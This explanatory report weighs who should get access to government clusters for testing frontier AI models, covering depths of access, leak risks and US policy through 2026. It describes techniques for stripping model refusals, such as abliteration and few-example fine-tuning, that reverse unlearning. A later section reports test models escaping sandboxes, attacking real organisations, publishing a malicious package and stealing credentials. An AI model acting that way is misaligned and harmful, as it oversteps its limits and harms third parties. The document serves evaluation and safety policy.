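# Who should be admitted to government AI evaluation clusters: intelligence agencies, new evaluation bodies and academic researchers

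## What is a government AI evaluation cluster, and what does admission to it allow?

A government AI evaluation cluster is a set of secured government computers on which a limited group of people run and test sensitive AI models. Once a company lets a government examine an unreleased model, someone has to decide who may use it: staff of an intelligence agency or a civilian testing body, scientists from an allied country, a private testing firm, or a university researcher with a promising experiment. The choice matters because the model may be better at hacking than anything on the market, and the company may have disabled the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

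Early testing of this kind is already routine. In the United States, the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI.

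### The model and the tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available. The research organisation RAND compares each model with the best ones at the time it was developed, so the standard rises with every generation.

Such a model is worth stealing for its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which encode what it can do. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines. Companies with closed models keep the weights private and give outsiders access through a controlled channel, usually a chat product or an API (an application programming interface, through which one program sends requests to another). Companies with open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Admission therefore matters mostly for closed models. CAISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation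 of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Any competent laboratory could have downloaded the same model and attempted the same evaluation.

An evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do and how well its protections hold. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from 2024, describes several kinds. Some are banks of questions that software grades. In others, the model acts as an agent that must break into a target computer and find a hidden "flag". Experts also probe the model by hand, and in "uplift" studies the institute compares people using the model with people using only existing tools such as internet search.

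Safeguards interfere with much of this testing. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them, so when a model refuses to write attack code, the tester can't tell whether it could have written it. Testers therefore ask for a safeguards-removed version, a copy whose refusals and filters the company has reduced or switched off. UK AISI wants this alongside the public version so that it can measure both the model's underlying ability and the protection its safeguards add. NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply such versions to CAISI. A dishonest tester would also want these versions most, because a model that never refuses will help with a real cyberattack as readily as with a simulated one.

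Apart from the safeguards, there is the matter of how far into the model a tester can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out three depths:

- With black-box access the tester sends the model requests and reads its outputs, sometimes including the reasoning it writes out before answering.
- With grey-box access the tester also sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, or its activations, the intermediate values inside the network as it processes a text.
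- With white-box access the tester can see and change everything. That includes computing gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the output, and fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights themselves.

A full model is one that a tester can open up in the white-box way, for modification as well as inspection.

People use the term "white-box access" inconsistently. Hurel and colleagues use it to cover the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. Charnock and colleagues treat documents and training data separately, and they point out that a company can offer some white-box tools through an API without transferring the weights. Someone who asks for white-box access may therefore want a copy of the weights or may only want to run experiments on them, which are very different requests for a security officer.

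Depth of access also varies independently of safeguards. A tester who can only send text prompts to a version of the model with its safeguards removed cannot steal the model but can still misuse it.

### Where the model runs

In the simplest arrangement, testers query the company's servers from their own desks. This covers nearly everything on UK AISI's 2024 list of needs, including a version of the model without refusals, switches for the safeguards and an API for fine-tuning. The company keeps the weights and can cut the connection at any time. But the test questions pass through the company's machines, so UK AISI wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests, to protect the integrity of the evaluations. Questions built on nuclear weapons secrets cannot go to an ordinary commercial server at all, whatever the company promises about logging.

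Alternatively, testers can work with the model in a room or on a system that the company controls. The usual safeguards, as Charnock and colleagues list them, are on-site rooms for reading documents, escorts and background screening of visitors. Inspectors and auditors in other industries routinely work this way. A company can risk showing more to people it can watch. But the company then watches the testers as they check its product, and it decides what equipment and hours they get.

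Alternatively, the company can copy the model's weights onto government computers, which are an evaluation cluster in the strict sense. The government can then use secret material in its tests without showing it to the company. But the company now has to trust the government, rather than the other way around, to guard the weights, which are its most valuable property, and to use them only as agreed.

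A transfer like this has happened at least once, though not for evaluation. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that researchers from all three weapons laboratories share. According to Keating's (2026) *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted by van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. The model was installed for research, such as the study of ageing plutonium, and demand among the laboratory's scientists was overwhelming from the start. The case shows that a leading company can be willing to put its weights on a government machine. It also suggests that once a model is there, people will find many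 uses for it besides testing.

It is harder to establish how much government *testing* happens this way. The published accounts mostly describe work on models that companies host themselves. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 "support testing in classified environments", but companies can run classified environments too, and NIST did not specify in its announcement where the weights are held. The White House finalised a framework for voluntary testing in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

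Under every arrangement, someone has to decide whom to admit. Admission may be a login to the company's API, a visitor's badge, or an account on a classified machine, which requires a security clearance (a government's finding, after a background check, that a person may see secrets). Who makes the decision, and how much damage a bad choice can do, depend on the arrangement.

### The 2024 plan for a government cluster

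The clearest official plan for a cluster in the strict sense is in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024. It directed the Department of Energy, acting mainly through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), to test whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological dangers. The department was to build "infrastructure capable of running classified and unclassified tests" and work out the technical and legal means of moving models, including companies' proprietary ones, into it quickly and securely. The first evaluation of a frontier model was due within 180 days, and the department would have at most 30 days after receiving the model to finish it. Where appropriate, the testers were to try fine-tuned versions as well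 as the model as delivered, so black-box access would not have been enough.

The National Security Agency (NSA) was to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, was to lead unclassified testing for most other dangers, including biological and chemical ones. But the Department of Energy was told to build a place for the models and a way to get them there. The next day, its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) presented the department and the NNSA as leading the work.

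In June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House said the old memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors.

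The new memorandum still provides for something like a cluster. It gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for high-security AI computing facilities and, subject to funding, an "AI test range". The range is for "national security use cases", which sounds more like checking whether AI tools work for soldiers and analysts than finding out whether a company's next product is dangerous in public hands, though the same machines could do both. The public text contains no equivalent of the 2024 instruction to test models for nuclear risk, but a classified annex, which the memorandum also requires, may contain one. Rescinding the 2024 instruction does not by itself dismantle whatever the Energy Department had built under it. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, now provides a separate route to classified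 testing for hacking ability.

### Four permissions inside one word

"Access" is ambiguous in these documents because it covers four permissions that a government or company can grant separately: to hold the weights, to run tests, to see the results and to publish them.

Permission to hold a model's weights is the hardest to take back. UK AISI notes that once a model's weights are public, people can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that no one can monitor, and the developer can never withdraw the model. A copy on a guarded government machine is far less exposed, but the same risks apply if it leaks. Few testers need to hold the weights. Some safety research, including part of UK AISI's own, does require access to them, but even then researchers may be able to work under technical controls that prevent copying.

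Most testers want permission to run tests, but its usefulness depends heavily on how much time they get. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and the private tester Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. UK AISI estimated in 2024 that a few days is enough for automated tests but that thorough work with experts takes several weeks, so a tester can be formally admitted and still lack the time for thorough work.

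Access to test results is separate from access to the tests. Inside UK AISI, staff work in named groups on a need-to-know basis, with one code name for the company and another for each pre-release exercise, so colleagues outside a group may not know which model it is testing. NSM-25 would have required every agency that tested a model for safety to share its results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, so far as secrecy rules allowed, even if the institute had no part in the test. Even the developer's right to know the results is unsettled. In 2024, UK AISI was still working out how to tell a company about findings that touched on national security.

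Publication is the permission that testers most often lack. UK AISI has written that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. This restriction matters little to an intelligence agency, but it matters much more to university researchers, whose careers depend on publishing, and to the public, who cannot check findings they cannot read. A professor might be allowed to run experiments on a full model and see every result, but to publish only what an official approves. Whether that professor has "access" depends on which of the four permissions the word refers to.

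### The candidates

Several kinds of organisation want some of these permissions or already have them. The NSA gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's national security computer systems. Its deputy director has said it wants access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The Energy Department's laboratories have the nuclear weapons knowledge needed to judge a model's answers on the subject. CAISI negotiates voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations. Its website now uses the name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the agreements of May 2026 use the old one. These American bodies also meet in a taskforce on national security testing, convened by CAISI, which had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026,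 according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the British government body that tests AI models before and after release. For the US government, it is also an example of another kind of candidate for admission, an allied government. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 and published their findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

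Outside government, private testers already work for the leading companies. They include METR, which measures AI's ability to carry out substantial tasks by itself; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals; and Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity. University researchers can study the internals of any model whose weights are public, but they need someone to give them access to those of a closed frontier model.

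## What does deeper access reveal, and what does each admitted party put at risk?

A tester who can only send questions to a model can show that it has a dangerous ability, but can hardly ever show that it lacks one. If the model gives working instructions for an attack, it has the ability. A poor answer could mean that the model doesn't know, that it has learned to hold back, or that the tester asked in the wrong way. Nobody can try every wording. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more possible prompts of 20 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour a tester has found is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

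*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying only on questioning a model. When it was published, outside auditors of closed models had little other access, as far as the public knew. Versions of models with their safeguards removed have since partly resolved one of the paper's complaints, that a black-box tester can't examine the model separately from its filters. Other weaknesses remain wherever the tester sees only outputs. A company that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations often don't match the reasoning behind its answers.

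### What a tester can do with the internals

Even seeing a model's next-word probabilities lets a tester measure its ability with less noise than sampling a few answers would, as Charnock and colleagues note. With gradients, a tester can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, while a black-box tester has to search more or less blindly. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. The advantage of having gradients is limited, because attackers can compute such prompts on an open-weight model and then try them on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

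Activations allow a different kind of test. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a model flatters users by echoing their politics. With questions alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for a slant. With activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess from them whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can tell, the model probably isn't keeping track, and that is better evidence than a pile of clean conversations. (The classifier might also just be too weak. Casper and colleagues describe these methods as imperfect.)

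A tester who can change the model can also remove its refusals. In one technique, known as abliteration, the tester compares the activations that harmful and harmless requests produce, looks for an internal pattern that accompanies refusal, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. Fine-tuning on very few examples of compliance also removes refusals. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API.

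To measure how much tampering adds, Che and colleagues suppressed a model's knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm, then tried to recover it. They applied eight methods of "unlearning" to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Unlearning is training meant to erase one body of knowledge and leave the rest intact. They saved each method's model at eight stages and added one that another team had released, for a total of 65 versions. They attacked every version in eleven ways. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model by disturbing its internal values, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

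Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 70% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. After the most successful unlearning method, it scored 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%. No fine-tuning attack used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps, and a single step restored more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One method mostly resisted, but it had badly damaged the model's ability to write fluent text.

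On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The team's members from UK AISI also ran a proprietary prompt attack that other co-authors had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions. A tester who fine-tunes will therefore seldom underestimate what a future prompt could extract, which is what a government wants to know before a release.

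These results come from one model with 8 billion weights, far smaller than frontier models, and Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently. The original model scored 70% on plain questions without any tampering, so a company could show testers what its model can do without the protection by letting them query the version from before the unlearning, without sharing any weights. But the testers would have to trust that this version really is unrestricted, and they wouldn't learn how easily a thief, or a customer using a fine-tuning service, could undo the protection in the public version.

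Researchers have since begun to standardise such tests. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit, collects tampering attacks and defences, including fine-tuning on both harmless and harmful data. It scores a model's general usefulness as well as its compliance with harmful requests, because an attack that makes a model compliant but much less capable poses little danger.

Anthropic's study of its own frontier models gives some idea of what access to internals adds. In July 2026 the company reported that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during hacking tests. Citing the models' written reasoning, it said they had believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic revised that account in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its researchers had re-run Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, after editing the evidence the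 model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its activations suggested, "weakly" in Anthropic's word, that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The re-runs look like the stronger part of this evidence, and an outside tester could do them without the model's weights, given control over the text it reads.

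So it makes sense to start with black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least this much, because it shows how the system behaves in practice and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. That leaves open when an auditor needs more. UK AISI has listed five ways to draw out a model's abilities: rewriting prompts, adjusting settings, breaking safeguards, fine-tuning the model, and giving it "scaffolding", meaning software tools such as internet access. Only fine-tuning necessarily changes the weights. The institute wrote in 2024 that, even with all five, it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the ceiling of what a determined user could achieve.

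### What a tester could leak, alter or misuse

The RUSI paper of May 2026 gives a detailed public account of the risks. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, in three workshops and individually, including people from frontier AI companies. They considered only private testing firms and independent researchers who work on closed models, not government testers, so their findings apply more directly to METR or a professor than to the NSA or CAISI. Google supported the project and, because it sells closed models, has an interest in how large these risks look. Even so, the paper's first recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

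They sort the risks into seven categories:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by "distillation", which means training a second model on the answers of the first.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the company's data and methods to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.
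- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets past the protections and leaves the model unchanged.
- Accidental exposure: a mistake makes sensitive material available to people who should not have it.
- Credential compromise: someone steals a tester's login.
- Access persistence: a login still works after the tester's job has ended, and someone exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, as an outcome that can follow from these.

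One of their examples closely resembles the problem of admitting academics. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had handed out copies, so its last real control was approving the recipients. Most of the other examples don't involve model testing. In August 2025, for instance, hackers stole access tokens belonging to a sales chatbot and used them to take customer data from companies' Salesforce systems. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are still hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. There is little public evidence that testers in particular leak models, although the LLaMA case is serious.

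The access–risk matrix sets these risks against kinds of access. The paper's summary counts six kinds, and the matrix has eight rows because it divides some of them more finely. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for an attack that would otherwise be much harder. "Medium" means that it helps appreciably, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are the ratings that Hurel and colleagues give to the four kinds of access that matter most for an evaluation cluster:

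| Risk | Asking questions | Reading internals | Changing internals | Access to the computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | medium | high | medium | medium |
| Capability reconstruction | low | medium | – | low |
| Model manipulation | – | – | high | medium |
| Safety bypass | high | medium | high | low |
| Weaponisation | medium | medium | high | medium |
| Accidental exposure | low | high | medium | medium |
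| Credential compromise | medium | medium | medium | high |
| Access persistence | medium | – | high | high |

Changing the internals is rated the most dangerous permission, but part of that rating needs adjusting for a cluster. Manipulation harms people who later use the altered model, and a tester who fine-tunes a disposable copy can't affect them unless that copy is put back into service. Reading the internals is rated "high" for theft on the assumption that the tester can access the raw weights. An interface that returned activations but kept the weights on the server would deserve a lower rating. Asking questions is also rated "high", for safety bypass, so no kind of access is free of risk.

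The ratings describe mechanisms, but a decision about admission also requires some idea of likelihood. That depends on who holds the access, which the matrix leaves out. Private testers often work for several rival companies, and Charnock and colleagues warn that they could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. A civilian institute that has tested dozens of models holds a record of their weaknesses, and Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation results "high" for accidental exposure. An agency that hacks foreign computers has an obvious use for a model that never refuses, and could use it that way without a leak. University researchers want to publish, and attackers could use any bypass they publish. Admitting an allied government brings in networks and staff that the host government doesn't control.

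Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on tacit knowledge, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

### How the risk grows with numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person with access to a model's weights has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, and that each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. The chance that nobody among *n* people leaks is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

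1 − 0.999ⁿ

This comes to about 4.9% a year for 50 people and about 39% for 500. On these assumptions, a cluster that admits every agency with an interest in AI would probably lose its models within a couple of years.

The 0.1% is invented, and the assumption that everyone carries the same risk is doubtful. If ten academics join the 50 staff, and their university accounts are easier to break into, so that each has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak, the total risk rises from 4.9% to about 9.5%, as much as if the staff had doubled. But if the same ten people work through an interface that never lets them copy the weights, they add very little to the risk of theft, so what people can take matters at least as much as how trustworthy they are.

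The assumption that each person's risk is independent is also doubtful. People in one facility share administrators, login systems and a network. Someone who steals an administrator's password may get access to everything that 50 people can reach, and a badly configured server exposes the model however well those people behave. Admitting fewer people doesn't reduce these dangers. For the same reason, the formula can exaggerate the risk of admitting more. If all the danger came from one server, the 500th user would add nothing to it.

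An admission decision should depend on the risk and value that one more person adds. By the same formula, the 51st person adds just under a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly risk of a leak. Admitting them is worthwhile if a year of their work is worth more than about a thousandth of the damage a leak would do. For a frontier model with serious hacking ability, even a thousandth of that damage may be large. A newcomer who repeats the automated tests that 50 colleagues already run would probably not justify the added risk, but someone who can run an experiment that none of the 50 knows how to run might justify it easily. UK AISI similarly argues that evaluation improves as more parties approach the problem from different angles.

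### When the model gets out by itself

Hurel and colleagues considered only risks that humans cause or make worse, and excluded models that misbehave on their own. But in July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all disclosed that models under test had targeted real systems outside the test.

OpenAI was the first to report an incident, on 21 July. Several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and had reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. That led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 test runs, three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations from test environments run by Irregular, the private cybersecurity tester. The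 models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, although their prompts said they did not.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with the same name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security firm, and the model stole the firm's credentials and used them to gain further access. An internal research model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it identified the target as real. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. A fourth incident happened in January 2026, in an environment from the same partner. Anthropic found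 it only in August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

UK AISI deliberately gives models internet access and disables some of their safety filters to see what they can do, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Agents had taken action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to institute figures quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026). There were 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). One contributing factor, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, was that nobody had explicitly told the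 agents what they must not do on the internet.

A background check on the staff would not have prevented any of this. The testers were a specialist security firm and a government institute, and nobody there stole a model or meant any harm. Reduced safeguards, some software tools and a route to the internet were enough to produce the models' behaviour, without anyone needing access to weights or activations. Even a tester with the shallowest access can therefore put strangers at risk, so the facility has to qualify for admission as well as the person.

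One tester's failure can also cost the others their access. Anthropic paused all outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them with conditions that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out for every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards:

- Run the tests in a sealed environment, by default with no internet access, and check the seal before every evaluation.
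- Before testing starts, have the model itself look for a way out, under close human supervision.
- Make sure that each task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for targets elsewhere.
- State the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the surroundings, which may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes beyond its limits.

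UK AISI wanted internet access because real attackers have it, and a sealed test may understate what a model could do in their hands. Anthropic allows exceptions to these conditions, working out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its limits.

### The admission test

Whoever decides on an application, whether it comes from an intelligence agency or a doctoral student, needs to settle three things:

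1. What would this party add? The answer should name findings that the people already inside would be unlikely to produce.
2. What would it expose? The weights are one item, along with test results, the use of an unrestricted model and the outside systems that a badly sealed test could reach. The applicant's facility counts here as much as its staff.
3. Would a shallower permission do? If the party could get the same findings with less access, it should have less.

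A university team might want to repeat the unlearning experiment on a closed frontier model. It would have a good case for doing so, since Che and colleagues established their result only on a small model and repeating it on a frontier model would add something important. Permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest in the matrix, but the team could fine-tune the model on the company's servers, through an interface that never released the weights. It would therefore have a weak case for holding a copy of the weights.

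A nuclear weapons laboratory with secret test questions, by contrast, must keep them on a classified system, so the model has to run there too. Most of the laboratory's scientists could do their work by typing questions and judging the answers, without permission to look inside the model.

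## Who has been admitted in the United States so far?

American AI companies began giving the federal government early access to their models in 2024, under voluntary agreements with the body that is now CAISI. CAISI was still the government's main tester in the spring of 2026. In June, President Trump made the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to need special treatment. Most of the documents up to that point are public, but the detailed rules that followed in August are not, and much of the later history comes from reporters' anonymous sources.

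### The agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Their agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In May 2026 a spokesperson described both partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported. A memorandum of understanding usually records the parties' intentions without binding them, so either company could probably stop.

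In November 2024 the institute brought other parts of government into the work. It set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, for which NIST named founding members from four departments:

- Defense: the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI in the armed forces.
- Energy: the department itself and ten of its national laboratories.
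- Homeland Security: among others, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks.
- Health and Human Services: the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

The members were to contribute experts and technical facilities, develop tests together and carry out joint "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model as an adversary would. Their subjects included nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, hacking and conventional military uses. More than eighteen months before Trump's order, the NSA belonged to a government AI testing group with a civilian chair.

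Membership in the taskforce doesn't guarantee access to any particular model. In May 2026 NIST wrote only that evaluators from across government "may participate" in CAISI's evaluations and that they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. CAISI could presumably bring in one Energy Department chemist for one test without giving the whole department access to the model. NIST didn't name the agencies that had joined any given test.

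Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. The office kept testing models, although Axios noted that observers had expected it to move from safety towards speeding up AI. The Commerce Department kept CAISI inside NIST and told it to work on evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. It also directed CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

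The office has since been renamed again and now appears on NIST's website as CAISSI. In November 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, which explains the "SI". The new name seems to have brought no new powers, since the duties on the page that concern other agencies and foreign regulation closely follow the 2025 wording, with "SI" in place of "AI". Journalists and NIST's older documents still use the old name.

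On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, which brought the number of participating developers to five. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release and to do research with the companies. They also support testing in classified environments, which matters for the taskforce members whose questions are secret. NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI strategy, America's AI Action Plan.

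NIST's announcement described the agreements in general terms. It confirmed the use of model versions with safeguards removed, but gave no minimum testing time and didn't specify how deeply testers could look inside a model. Microsoft made a similar arrangement with Britain at the same time. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presented the two partnerships as an exchange, in which governments bring national security expertise and Microsoft brings experience running AI systems at scale.

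The May announcement is missing from NIST's later list of the centre's news and publications, although the list goes back to 2024 and includes the DeepSeek evaluation of April 2026. The omission alone doesn't show that the agreements have ended.

### The dispute of May 2026

By the time CAISI made its announcement, other officials were already working on plans to give another agency the lead. In April Anthropic had withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Late that month the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, held two meetings with companies and trade groups about the dangers of such models. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering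 safety review for new AI models* (2026). Such testing would have been narrower than a check on everything a company is about to sell.

CAISI's leadership was also unsettled. Chris Fall, its director at the time of the agreements, had recently taken over. Axios wrote that the previous director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had reportedly lost the job after four days.

Later in May, as Trump prepared to travel to China, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post report by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described an administration "sharply split" over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. Commerce officials were on one side and national security aides on the other. One person called the dispute a "knife fight". Two people described the plan anonymously because it was not yet public, so the details of who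 wanted what are uncertain.

The final order is much firmer evidence of such a dispute, because it moved authority in the direction the anonymous sources had described. Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May, and the text Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). An earlier version reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, while the signed order allows up to 30.

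### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The rules on testing are in section 3 of the order, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment". It gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to create a test and a framework for using it. The three were the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA director; and Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

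The White House text divides the work as follows:

| Office | Building the test and the framework | Deciding what counts as a covered frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | joint lead | decides |
| CISA | joint lead | consulted |
| Treasury | joint lead | not named |
| National Cyber Director | consulted | consulted |
| President's science and technology assistant | consulted | consulted |
| NIST, for Commerce | consulted | not named |

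Other War Department representatives may also advise on the decision "as appropriate". The leads must coordinate with other agencies on the same loose terms, so they can bring in CAISI or an Energy Department laboratory but don't have to.

Clause (a) requires the three leads to develop and maintain "a classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. This one covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside section 3. CAISI's duties, by contrast, include biological and chemical weapons.

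The process must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director makes "such a determination". Read strictly, that phrase refers to setting the threshold. DiMolfetta reads it to mean that the director also decides whether each model meets it. The difference may be small in practice, since whoever sets a secret threshold is best placed to judge whether a model has passed it. But under the narrower reading, another agency could run the test and apply the NSA's threshold.

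Clause (a) also contains the section's only mention of researchers. The government is to share its assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", so officials could choose to give a university scientist some results. The clause does not authorize anyone outside government to run the tests.

Clause (b) requires the leads to design a voluntary framework with three parts. In the first, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. Developers start this process, so the framework depends on them to bring models forward.

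In the second part, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports have often shortened this to 30 days before public release, which is a different date. If a company plans to give a model to selected partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 December, the access period would start no earlier than 1 September and end on 1 October, two months before the public could use the model. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that offered three days would still meet the order's terms, though testers could do little more than run automated tests in that time.

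The order makes this access conditional on "appropriate" rules about these matters:

- whom the testers may tell about the model and its results;
- how they protect the computers and the company's trade secrets;
- how they guard against a careless or dishonest colleague;
- what the government may do with the model.

The rule on use affects the NSA most directly, because the agency could use the same model to test American defences or break into foreign networks. The order lists these subjects but leaves the details to the framework. It also doesn't specify whether access means a login to the company's servers or a copy of the weights on a government machine.

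Under the third part, developers and the government together choose the trusted partners who get a covered model early. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, so a partner might receive the model to defend its own network and never evaluate it for anyone else. Section 2 separately asks Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate", easier to get for government agencies and for operators such as rural hospitals and community banks.

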